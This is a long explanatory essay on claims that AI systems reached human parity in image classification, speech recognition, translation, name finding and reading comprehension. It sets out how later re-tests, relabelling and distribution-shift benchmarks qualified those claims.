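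The 2017 round was the last, and the organisers gave more than one reason for stopping. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, the slides for a talk at the closing workshop, said they were handing the contest to Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to democratise data. They also wanted the field to move on from naming objects to "human-level understanding", which they illustrated with a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him steps on the scale as a prank. The workshop's page, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017), promised a focus on unanswered questions. Grainger College of Engineering's *Illinois IFP places second in ImageNet Challenge*, a news item about a competing team, attributed this new focus to algorithms surpassing human perception. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, similarly wrote in a later article that the contest ended once its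 best models had reached superhuman accuracy (Li and Krishna, 2022, *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*).

This is redirection, and the organisers announced it as such, but it left the old test open. ImageNet (2017) told competitors that Kaggle would host all three tasks from then on, and Li and Krishna report that the best error rate had fallen to 1.2% by 2022. Not all specialists thought that reaching the human score meant solving the dataset. Six years after Microsoft's paper, the organisers of a workshop on the dataset wrote that models were only "getting close to" solving it (NeurIPS, *ImageNet*).

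### A second test set from the same recipe

The most basic re-test was to rebuild the test set with new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) did this for the same 1,000 categories, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new set, known as ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

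One possible cause was overfitting to the test set. ImageNet's classification photographs had not changed since 2012. When thousands of researchers keep whichever variant of a system scores best on the same photographs, some of the measured improvement is luck, even if no system trains on those photographs. If this were the cause, the newest record-holders should lose the most accuracy on new photographs, because they come out of the most rounds of selection, and the systems' ranking should change.

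Recht and colleagues found that the models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the new test as on the old one. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old photographs corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new ones, so the best models lost the least accuracy. They concluded that the models had not adapted to the old test, and that the new photographs were slightly harder in a way the models could not handle.

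A small change in the mix of photographs can produce this pattern, even if no classifier has memorised anything. Suppose a weak classifier gets 90% of easy photographs and 40% of hard ones right, and a strong classifier gets 94% and 60%. If the old test is 80% easy, they score 80% and 87.2%. If the new test is 60% easy, they score 70% and 80.4%. Both lose accuracy and the strong classifier stays ahead, but its lead grows from 7.2 points to 10.4 because the new test has more hard photographs, where the difference between the two is larger.

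The result fits Moritz Hardt's finding that model rankings, unlike accuracy figures, carry over to new data. Accuracy fell by more than ten points even though Recht and colleagues had tried hard to avoid any distribution shift. A user's own photographs will usually differ from ImageNet's much more than the new test photographs did.

### Giving the re-test to people

The new photographs might have been bad, so a group that included Recht calibrated the re-test by giving it to people. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained five people over a year. These labellers went through 40,000 photographs from the old and new sets, marking every category that could reasonably count as correct, and then took the test themselves.

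The five trained labellers were as accurate on the new photographs as on the old, while every model did worse on the new ones. This is strong evidence that the drop reflects a weakness in the classifiers. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five labellers. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, people were still 4 points ahead of the best model on the old photographs and 10 points ahead on the new.

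By this measure, the declaration came about five years too early. But Shankar and colleagues didn't allow five guesses, as the earlier comparison had, and their labellers trained far longer than Karpathy did. Their study therefore raised the human standard as well as correcting the machine's score, and a seller could fairly argue that no customer has a year to train for the task.

### Blurring the picture and moving the object

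Other re-tests changed the photographs on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. In ImageNet-C, a program adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage to ImageNet's own photographs. They compared AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, with later networks up to ResNet, the type of network He and his colleagues used to win in 2015.

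ResNet was more accurate overall, but its relative robustness had hardly changed. Relative robustness measures how much accuracy a system loses when the picture gets worse. Suppose an old classifier falls from 60% to 30% in fog and a new one falls from 75% to 45%. The new one is more accurate in fog, but both lose 30 points. Russakovsky and colleagues had expected robustness to filters to be among the easier problems to fix. After several years of record scores, the related problem of noise and blur remained.

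The remedies came from people who worked on the problem directly. The revised version of *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reported several methods that helped. One was designed to defend against adversarial examples, though attackers had already found a way around it.

*ObjectNet*, published by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues in December 2019, tested whether classifiers rely on seeing things in their usual places. Its photographs show objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. The set has about 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, roughly 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, according to the ObjectNet entry in Codesota, an online directory of benchmarks. Classifiers' performance was 40 to 45% lower than on other benchmarks.

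That is a far bigger drop than on ImageNetV2, but ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original test, while ObjectNet removes clues that are often available in real life, such as a chair standing upright on a floor. A classifier can reasonably use those clues, but one that does may fail when a robot meets a chair that has fallen over.

### Effective robustness

If better classifiers do better on every test, a high score on new photographs may only mean that a system is good in general. Effective robustness accounts for this by taking a classifier's accuracy under shift and subtracting the accuracy predicted from its ordinary test score. Researchers make this prediction by fitting a line through the scores of ordinary classifiers.

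Suppose three ordinary classifiers score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old photographs and 47%, 57% and 70% on the new. The averages are 70 and 58. The slope of the best-fitting line is found by multiplying each classifier's distance from the old average by its distance from the new one, adding up the results, and dividing by the sum of the squared distances from the old average: (110 + 0 + 120) / 200 = 1.15. The line passes through the two averages, so the predicted new score is 1.15 × (old score) − 22.5. Two more classifiers can then be compared with this line, one specially trained for robustness and one that is simply larger.

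| Classifier | Old photographs | New photographs | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special training | 70 | 66 | 58.0 | +8.0 |
| Larger | 84 | 74 | 74.1 | −0.1 |

The special training improved effective robustness, which ordinary progress does not. But the larger classifier gets 74% of the new photographs right, so it is the better choice for a customer who cares only about those photographs. Researchers can use effective robustness to judge whether a technique has dealt with the shift itself, but it can mislead people choosing a product.

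*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most of the techniques tested gave no robustness to natural shifts, such as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but fell far short of closing the gaps.

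They also observed that most robustness research dealt with artificial changes to images. The number of robustness papers grew quickly after 2015, but that count includes methods that protect a classifier from computer-generated noise. On this evidence, such methods may do nothing for someone whose photographs differ from ImageNet's in ordinary ways.

### Did general progress close the gaps?

The sufficiency prediction would gain support if the failures shrank without anyone working on them specifically. Boris Katz, one of ObjectNet's creators, expected otherwise in 2019. He said in MIT News' *Object recognition dataset stumped world's best computer vision models* that feeding classifiers huge amounts of data brought "diminishing returns", and he hoped the dataset would lead to new techniques.

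In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the web instead of from ImageNet's labels. It can classify a photograph by choosing the best-fitting category name, without any training on ImageNet. *TRACER* (2026) compares a small version of CLIP used this way with versions that were fine-tuned, or trained further, on ImageNet. The fine-tuning methods include LP-FT, which is older, and the paper's own method, also called TRACER, which is designed to preserve robustness.

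| Test | CLIP without ImageNet training | LP-FT | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | 77.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because classifiers failed on them) | 50.0% | 49.3% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 50.3% | 53.7% |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |

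Scores can be compared within a row but not directly between rows, because some of the tests use far fewer than 1,000 categories, which makes guessing easier. LP-FT raised CLIP's score by 14 points on ImageNet but hardly raised it on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 5 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and toys. Much of what the model learned from ImageNet helped only on photographs like ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues found stable rankings among classifiers that had all learned from ImageNet, but that stability does not extend to the version of CLIP with no such training, which ranks below the LP-FT version on ImageNet and above it on ImageNet-R.

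TRACER beats LP-FT by an average of about 4 points across the five shifted tests, so dedicated robustness work still helps, but scale has helped more. In 2022 Google's CoCa, a much larger model trained on billions of labelled and captioned pictures, scored 86.3% on ImageNet and 82.7% on ObjectNet without fine-tuning on ImageNet. That score already contradicted Katz's forecast on Katz's own dataset. General progress has closed most of the ObjectNet gap for systems of that size.

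Researchers still needed to study the problem. They knew that varied data helped partly because Taori and colleagues and others had measured it, and people who build large models can check them against the same re-tests. Small models that have to run on a phone or a camera also can't take full advantage of scale, and research for such cases continues. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) examines ways to adjust a model to unfamiliar pictures while it is in use, and its fifteen datasets include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

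### Errors in the answer key

Part of the remaining gap for the newest systems comes from the labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the photographs fit more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, compared with 5 to 6% for multimodal language models (chatbots that also accept images).

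The difference between the two groups makes sense if classifiers trained on ImageNet also learn its labelling habits, right or wrong. A chatbot that hasn't learned those habits is marked wrong for some correct answers. Some of the gains in earlier record scores probably also came from learning these habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had already found that recent improvements were substantially smaller when measured with more careful labels.

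Re-tests also contain wrong labels, and the problem is worst in those made up of photographs that a classifier got wrong. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 photographs have wrong labels, and a classifier correctly names the object in all of these and in 95% of the other 8,800. It makes 440 real errors, but it is also marked wrong on the 1,200 mislabeled photographs. If these 1,640 apparent failures are collected as a "hard" test set, 73% of the labels in that set are wrong.

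ImageNet-Hard is a collection of pictures that earlier classifiers got wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of its labels are wrong. Part of that estimate rests on 450 items labelled by a single adult volunteer, a weakness it shares with the human baseline of 2015. Other ways of correcting for the volunteer's mistakes give 44% or 47%.

Dismissing re-tests as unfair was therefore reasonable in some cases. The objection is much weaker for ImageNetV2, where trained people's accuracy did not drop.

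### Was the delay neglect?

The first version of ImageNet-C appeared about three and a half years after Microsoft's paper, ImageNetV2 after four years, and ObjectNet after nearly five. The failures could have been known throughout that time. Russakovsky and colleagues had published their list in 2014, and Barbu and colleagues said in 2019 that the biases of datasets such as ImageNet were "well known". The techniques needed to make ImageNetV2 already existed in 2015, since it repeated a procedure from years before.

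The contest allows a rough comparison between classification, which people had called solved, and finding every object in a crowded scene, where nobody claimed human parity and the winning score in 2017 was 0.73 out of 1. In the final year, the organisers added 5,500 new test photographs for the crowded-scene task but none for classification. The classification photographs had stayed the same since 2012, three years before the declaration, so the declaration can't be why the organisers began reusing them, although it may have removed a reason to replace them.

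The other evidence supports the same conclusion. Entries rose in the two years after the declaration, and researchers were studying robustness, though mostly to artificial changes such as blur. These were easier to test, since a program can blur 50,000 photographs overnight, while ObjectNet needed people to arrange and photograph thousands of objects. Researchers might well have chosen blur for that reason even if nobody had mentioned human performance.

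Natural distribution shift probably got less attention than it deserved in the years before the re-tests, but this looks more like delay than strict neglect. The more likely causes are the convenience of artificial tests and the habit of reusing one set of photographs. Volkov and colleagues report that accuracy on ImageNet was still the most common measure in visual recognition in 2026. Microsoft was already using its classifier to sort customers' holiday pictures, where a mistake does little harm. The same delay would matter far more for medical images or faces.

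## Re-tests of human parity in speech, translation and text analysis

The first re-test of Microsoft's ImageNet claim with newly collected photographs came four years later. Researchers tested similar claims in speech and translation within months. Text analysis also has a slower case, in which many specialists came to regard a task as solved though no single company had announced that it was.

### Finding names in text

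Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and sorting them into types such as people, organisations and places. Hospitals can use it to remove patients' names from records. The Message Understanding Conference (MUC), a series of US government contests, set the task in 1995.

The usual score, F, combines two percentages. Recall (R) is the share of the names in the text that a program finds, and precision (P) is the share of its answers that are right. F is 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either P or R is low. The best program in the 1995 contest scored 96.

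Companies were soon selling entity extraction programs. In *Entity Extraction is a Boring Solved Problem – or is it?*, Vilain, Su and Lubar (2007) set out to contradict what they called the prevailing opinion, that the problem was solved. They ran five programs from companies and research groups on three kinds of English text.

| Text | Range of F across the five programs |
|---|---|
| Ten news stories like those in the contest | 68.5 to 94.3 |
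| Forty business stories from news websites | 69.1 to 80.1 |
| Annual reports of eight large companies | 36.4 to 74.5 |

The program with the lowest score found only 28% of the names in the annual reports, and 52% of its answers were right, so its F-score was 36.4 (2 × 52 × 28 / (52 + 28)).

Small differences in writing style caused much of the error. Newspapers shorten "3M Corporation" to "3M", but the annual reports shorten it to "the Corporation", which most of the programs usually missed. The business websites often left out "Inc.", which contributed to 81% of the cases where the researchers' own program missed an organisation. Vilain and colleagues thought human readers would hardly notice such differences, though they didn't test this. Their news sample was tiny, but the programs' scores fell too far on the annual reports for sample size to explain the drop.

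Six years later, Marrero and colleagues still reported a "general belief that Named Entity Recognition is a solved task" in *Named entity recognition* (2013). They argued that the task was far from solved and wanted to bring it back into research, which implies that researchers had moved away from it.

The dates of the contests only partly support Marrero and colleagues. According to *The history of named entity recognition* (Santos, 2021), MUC ended in 1998, the CoNLL conference held its contests on names in 2002 and 2003, and another series, ACE, ran from 2002 to 2008. All three had been over for years when they wrote. But CoNLL changes its topic regularly, and ACE's successor required programs to identify which real person or company a name referred to, a harder task that includes finding the name first. Smaller contests on chemical names and on German text also took place in 2013 and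 2014.

Later contests on finding names in general text were harder. *Large Language Models aren't all that you need* (2024), a report on one team's entry, traces the change from four types of name in 2003, through new and emerging names in 2017, to more than thirty types in the second MultiCoNER contest. Fetahu, Kar and colleagues (2023), who ran that contest at Amazon, describe it in *SemEval-2023 Task 2* as one of the most popular of its year. Performance dropped by an average of 10% on noisy text, and titles of films or books and names of products were the hardest to find.

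Between contests, researchers kept competing on the CoNLL test of 2003, which consists of Reuters news stories from December 1996. In *HardEval*, Bernier-Colborne and Langlais (2020) examined the errors modern programs made on it. One hard word was "Santa", which is usually part of a place name in the training stories, such as Santa Barbara, but mostly part of a company name, Santa Fe Pacific Gold, in the test stories. Words like this, whose usual label in training is wrong in the test, make up only 2.4% of the test. BERT, a Google language model and the best of the four programs, mislabelled 27% of them, and they accounted for about a third of its errors.

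Bernier-Colborne and Langlais also trained the programs on five sources of text and tested them on a sixth. BERT's F-score averaged 84 across the six possible choices of test source, compared with 89 when it was trained and tested on all the sources together. It was 75 when the test source was telephone conversations. The programs had a sixth less training data when one source was left out, so the change of source doesn't account for all of the drop.

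A program trained on old news stories could also fail to recognize new names. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (Liu and Ritter, 2022) tested more than twenty models trained on the 1996 stories. The new test used Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 2020, labelled in the style of the original test. One older neural network lost 20% of its score. Models built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, lost almost nothing, and several did slightly better on the new stories.

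These later models had first learned from huge collections of unlabelled text, some of it as recent as 2019. Liu and Ritter attribute most of the older models' losses to the age of the text they had learned from. Each extra point on the old test went with 2.7 extra points on the new one, so, as with ImageNet, the better models had improved by more than the old scores suggested. There was no sign that years of competition on the same stories had produced gains that didn't carry over to new ones. Work after 2013 had repaired one of the task's main weaknesses.

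On ordinary news, the best programs now have little measurable room to improve. When Liu and Ritter relabelled the old test stories, their labels matched the official ones with an F score of 95.5, less than a point above the best program's 94.6. Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, found mistakes in the official labels, and correcting them raised five models' scores by 0.6 to 1.0 points. These results support the sufficiency prediction for this kind of text.

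Other kinds of text are still difficult. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, trained eight small language models to recognise named entities. Their best score on the CoNLL test was 93.9, level with good specialised programs, but on biomedical text it was 79.7, four points below the best specialised program. The models had trained on biomedical examples too, so the lower score reflects a harder task rather than distribution shift. These results are weak evidence about the largest language models of 2026, which are many times bigger. Seow and colleagues (2025) tested popular methods on text about the 2024 elections in Australia and concluded that pre-trained programs still have trouble with new and ambiguous names.

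### Telephone conversations

Microsoft claimed human parity in conversational speech recognition in October 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) used a test that the US standards institute NIST had set in 2000, on the same kind of telephone speech that DARPA had paid researchers to work on. The test includes Switchboard conversations, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome conversations, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

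The score is the word error rate, as in DARPA's evaluations. Suppose someone says "I said I would call her back at ten" and the system writes "said I would call him back at about ten". It has dropped one word, replaced one and added one. The speaker used nine words, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. Replacing "her" with "him" counts the same as dropping the first "I", although only the replacement could lead to a call to the wrong person.

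*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates on Switchboard of 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, and an estimated 4% for people. Xiong and colleagues traced the human figure to a "personal communication" with no data that anyone could check, so they measured human error themselves. A company already transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, with one person typing and a second correcting. The researchers added the NIST recordings to one week's batch without comment.

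On Switchboard, the transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% and Microsoft's system had 5.8%. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so the difference is roughly 21 words. If each word were an independent trial, the standard error of the human rate alone would be √(0.059 × 0.941 / 21,400), or 0.16 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point difference. The result supports the claim that the system matched these transcribers, but not that it was better.

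IBM, which had a competing system, hired its own transcribers to check the claim of human parity in speech recognition. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people transcribe the recordings and a fourth, more senior person correct each version.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
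| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after correction | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM's system beat the human standard that Microsoft had used, but Saon and colleagues declined to claim parity because their best transcriber had outperformed the system. They called parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

The two teams measured different kinds of human performance. Microsoft measured professionals doing their ordinary work, which is what a customer would normally pay for. IBM's transcribers listened to each recording three or four times and spent twelve to fourteen times its length on their first version. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that they also knew about the experiment. IBM took the lowest of their error rates as the human level. Much of the difference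 on CallHome came from omitted words, which a transcriber may miss when hurrying. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times.

Saon and colleagues found a more serious problem with the test. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part, 36 also appeared in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A low error rate on that part therefore partly reflects how well a system handles voices it was trained on. The training data also consisted almost entirely of conversations between strangers, so CallHome was a case of distribution shift. The machine's error rate rose far more from Switchboard to CallHome than the error rate of IBM's transcribers did.

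Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1% on the Switchboard benchmark in August 2017, matching the best human transcriber in IBM's tests. By 2022 the best published rate was 4.3%, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

### What a quiet telephone line leaves out

Awni Hannun, who had helped build Baidu's speech system, replied to the parity claims in 2017 with an essay, *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*. He compared them to judging a self-driving car by its performance in one town on a sunny day without traffic. Switchboard's speakers are mostly American, all native in English, and each has a separate microphone with little background noise. In a moving car, the noise can be 5 decibels stronger than the voice, or about three times as powerful. Hannun wrote that people usually still understand each other in these conditions, while the error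 rates of speech systems rise steeply.

He also objected to the score. At an error rate of 5%, a system gets about one word in twenty wrong, so if sentences are twenty words long and the errors are spread evenly, every sentence contains a mistake. In his experience, people's mistakes changed the meaning less often than the system's did. Microsoft's own analysis had found one such difference. People rarely confused "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to tell the speaker to go on, but Microsoft's system often did. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a follow-up from Microsoft, found that the other common errors were very similar for people and the machine.

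In 2015, Hannun and his colleagues at Baidu reported human-level accuracy on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and suspected there was little room for further improvement on such speech. Their error rate was 5.3%, and within about six years other researchers had cut it to 1.4%.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's speech system Whisper, notes that machines that beat people on LibriSpeech still did much worse than people on other recordings. It attributes this to a difference in preparation. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually never studied it, so the score reflects a general ability to understand speech. A typical system has trained on hundreds of hours of LibriSpeech, so its score reflects how well it does on similar recordings.

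OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet and tested it on datasets it had not been specifically trained for. The error rates below compare Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a Facebook model trained on LibriSpeech.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Common Voice (volunteers reading sentences) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
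| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 tied on the benchmark, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other datasets. It therefore has much higher effective robustness, a term Taori and colleagues used for image classifiers. The comparison slightly favors Whisper because wav2vec 2.0 ran without the separate language model that engineers often add to it. Whisper also did worse on Switchboard than Microsoft's system did six years earlier. This comparison is rough because the scoring rules differ, but it suggests how much Microsoft's system gained from training on conversations like those in the test.

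OpenAI also added pub noise to LibriSpeech recordings. Several models trained on LibriSpeech were more accurate than Whisper when the noise was faint, but Whisper was more accurate than all of them when the speech was less than 10 decibels above the noise. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, transcribers working without computer assistance were more accurate than Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. This is a fairer claim of near-parity than Microsoft's because the recordings were more varied, though the sample was small and OpenAI was testing its own product.

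Hannun's list of failures had therefore shrunk considerably in five years, mostly through training on more varied data. He had doubted that more data alone would be enough, because nobody could collect transcripts for every accent and language. OpenAI's results partly support him. Across languages, Whisper's error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in training data. At that rate, cutting a language's errors to a quarter takes 256 times as much data, which may not exist for a language with few speakers.

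Meetings also remain difficult to transcribe. NVIDIA's 2025 model Canary-Qwen had an error rate of about 1.6% on clean LibriSpeech recordings but 10% on AMI meetings, even though the speakers wore headsets and NVIDIA had trained the model partly on other AMI recordings. Average error rates can also hide poor results for some groups of speakers, and some systems add sentences that nobody spoke.

Microsoft's project page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity "a moving target" and extends the goal to meetings, noisy places and distant microphones. This is redirection to a harder version of the problem, which includes several of the old failures but not accents, which Hannun put first.

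### Chinese news in English

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers led by Hany Hassan reported that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They used material from WMT, a yearly translation contest. Bilingual raters scored each translated sentence without seeing the rest of the article. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations.

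This definition makes parity easier to claim when the test is small. Suppose raters compare two translations of each sentence and prefer the human one 53% of the time. With 100 sentences, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, so a lead of 3 points over an even split could easily be luck. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.5 points, and the same lead is six times as large. The machine is equally good in both cases, but it would reach parity only in the smaller test. Microsoft's test used many more than 100 sentences, but any test of this kind can miss a small enough difference.

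Two groups published re-tests by the end of August 2018, using the translations that Microsoft had released. Antonio Toral and colleagues looked at where the source text came from. About half of the "Chinese" sentences were translations of English news, and translated text tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing. Raters significantly preferred the human translations of the sentences that Chinese journalists had written. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations than other raters did.

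Samuel Läubli and colleagues asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations for accuracy of meaning. The translators showed no significant preference for the human version when they judged single sentences, but they preferred it when they judged whole articles. Some errors are visible only in context. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, for instance, so a system that translates one sentence at a time may have to guess the pronoun. If it supplies "he" when the previous sentence was about a woman, a rater who sees only the one sentence can't catch the error.

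In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) mostly complains that researchers understate what language systems can do, but he calls this declaration an especially clear example of hype, writing that it "severely overstates what has been accomplished". Both re-tests were done to check the declaration, so they are strong evidence for provocation. They took little work, as the theory of provocation predicts, because they used existing translations and needed only new raters and some sorting of the sentences.

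From 2019, WMT's organisers used only texts originally written in the source language, and they began to show raters sentences in the order of the article. Even under these stricter rules, raters scored a Facebook system above the human translation in that year's English to German contest. A human reference translation is one translator's work, often done quickly, so a system can beat it without being better than a careful professional.

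The contest continued after large language models took over the top places. The title of the 2024 report by Tom Kocmi and colleagues said that the era of such models had arrived but that machine translation was "not solved yet". That year's round included literary texts, speech and social media posts as well as news. The title of the 2025 report called for an end to evaluation on easy test sets, and the organisers chose passages they expected to be difficult for systems. CASP's organisers did much the same with proteins. In both contests, this choice makes the results less useful for judging performance on ordinary cases.

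### Answers from a paragraph

The reading comprehension claims of January 2018 were based on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. It contains more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the answer to each is a phrase in the paragraph. Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba each reported that its system's answers exactly matched the accepted ones about 82.5% of the time, slightly above the human figure of 82.3%. News outlets said machines could now read better than people.

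The human figure was low partly because of the scoring. Someone who answers "the Norman conquest" when the accepted answers leave out "conquest" gets no credit for an exact match. Systems trained on thousands of answers can learn where the people who wrote them tended to begin and end an answer. People were still ahead on the more lenient F score, which gives credit for overlapping words.

Six months earlier, in July 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University had reported a much worse problem. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. For example, if a paragraph says that an engineer named Holm designed a bridge in Bergen, and the question asks who designed it, the added sentence might say that an engineer named Dahl designed the tunnel in Tromsø. This doesn't change the answer and would mislead few people, but it lowered the average F score of sixteen systems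 from 75 to 36.

These are adversarial examples, although the change is a whole sentence instead of faint specks on an image. They show that the systems relied heavily on finding words that resembled the question. They appeared half a year before the claims, so they can't be a response to them, and this case is not evidence of provocation. It fits MacKenzie's certainty trough better, because specialists had published the weakness and others still announced that machines could read.

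Pranav Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang also acted quickly, releasing a second version of SQuAD in June 2018. It added more than 50,000 questions that can't be answered from the paragraph but were written to resemble answerable ones. A strong system that had scored 86 on the first version scored 66 on the second. Some of the word matching that had failed on the distracting sentences also failed on the new questions, so researchers who moved to the harder benchmark still had to deal with part of that weakness.

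### When the critics are out of date

Bowman, a researcher at New York University, uses the distracting sentences to make the opposite complaint, that researchers were still citing Jia and Liang years later as evidence about current systems, even though the best systems had changed completely. He collected F scores for three of them.

| System | Year | SQuAD | One distracting sentence | Most damaging of several |
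|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

In Bowman's figures for the hardest condition, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. The distracting sentences also did less damage, lowering ReasoNet's score by 42 points and XLNet's by 20. Neither newer system was built specially to resist them. The weakness was shrinking, but 20 points is still a large drop from a sentence that most people would ignore.

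Critics also tend to study old systems because careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and half examined only BERT, from 2018. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have studied with almost the same methods, scored 96%. Readers of the literature on a task are therefore likely to compare the newest successes with failures from several years earlier.

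He also criticizes tests that researchers build by keeping only questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the test however good it is. Even if it answers 99% of questions correctly, testers can still collect a thousand of its errors. Such a test can be useful for finding out what kinds of mistakes remain, but readers can't tell from the score alone how common those mistakes are.

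Bowman thinks this habit of exaggerating AI's failures does harm. A company that sees its system working well will stop listening to researchers who say that it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings about bias too. A field that doesn't correct exaggerated claims of failure will also "waste its time solving problems that it doesn't actually have". This is the opposite of neglecting real problems, but counting robustness papers doesn't distinguish the two. Bowman doesn't measure how much effort researchers wasted in this way, or show that any company ignored a warning because of exaggerated claims.

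His argument weakens some of the evidence for neglect in language tasks. Vilain's 2007 results and Jia and Liang's 2017 results show that people called these tasks solved too early, but not that the failures persist. Liu and Ritter's re-test suggests that one of the failures, on names in the news, has largely disappeared.

### Did a yearly contest make the difference?

| Task | Claim | First major re-test | Delay | Standing yearly contest at the time |
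|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in text | Common belief by 2007 | 2007 | Unknown | Not for general English news |
| Telephone speech | October 2016 | March 2017 | 5 months | None for this test |
| Translation | March 2018 | August 2018 | 5 months | Yes, WMT |
| Reading comprehension | January 2018 | July 2017 | Before the claim | No, but a public leaderboard |

The speech and translation cases best fit the explanation that parity claims provoke re-tests. Saon and colleagues at IBM wrote that they measured human performance "in trying to verify" Microsoft's statement, and the translation critics were responding to a specific paper. Both disputes started without a yearly contest. IBM had a commercial reason to check a rival's claim, and the test material was available in both cases.

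A contest seems to matter more for how the field responds to criticism. WMT's organisers had another round to plan, so they could change its rules within a year to address the critics' two main objections, and the new rules applied to every team that entered. Vilain and colleagues had no contest whose rules they could change. Their paper gave good reasons to test programs on company reports and carelessly written web pages, but researchers kept reporting scores on news from 1996, and a large contest on emerging names came only ten years later.

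Of the four problems, finding names in text therefore came closest to being neglected, though the case is not strong. The main contests ended while well-documented failures remained, and specialists said at the time that people were staying away because they believed the problem was solved. But other researchers were working on biomedical names and on linking names to real people. The method that eventually helped most, learning from huge amounts of unlabelled text, came from general language research, and more work on names alone might not have produced it sooner.

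The comparison between WMT and the name contests is also unfair in one respect, because translation has a large market and professionals who can judge the results and have a stake in them. These advantages might have sustained the scrutiny without a contest, and they may be why WMT survived. By contrast, few people outside the field would notice if a program missed "the Corporation" in an annual report.

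Contest organisers also have an interest in saying that their problem is unsolved, because a solved problem needs no contest, so it is worth checking the ratings behind WMT's 2024 verdict as well as the paper's title. But CASP's organisers declared the problem of predicting single protein structures largely solved while they still depended on grants to run the next round.

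## Adversarial tests: image classifiers and Go programs

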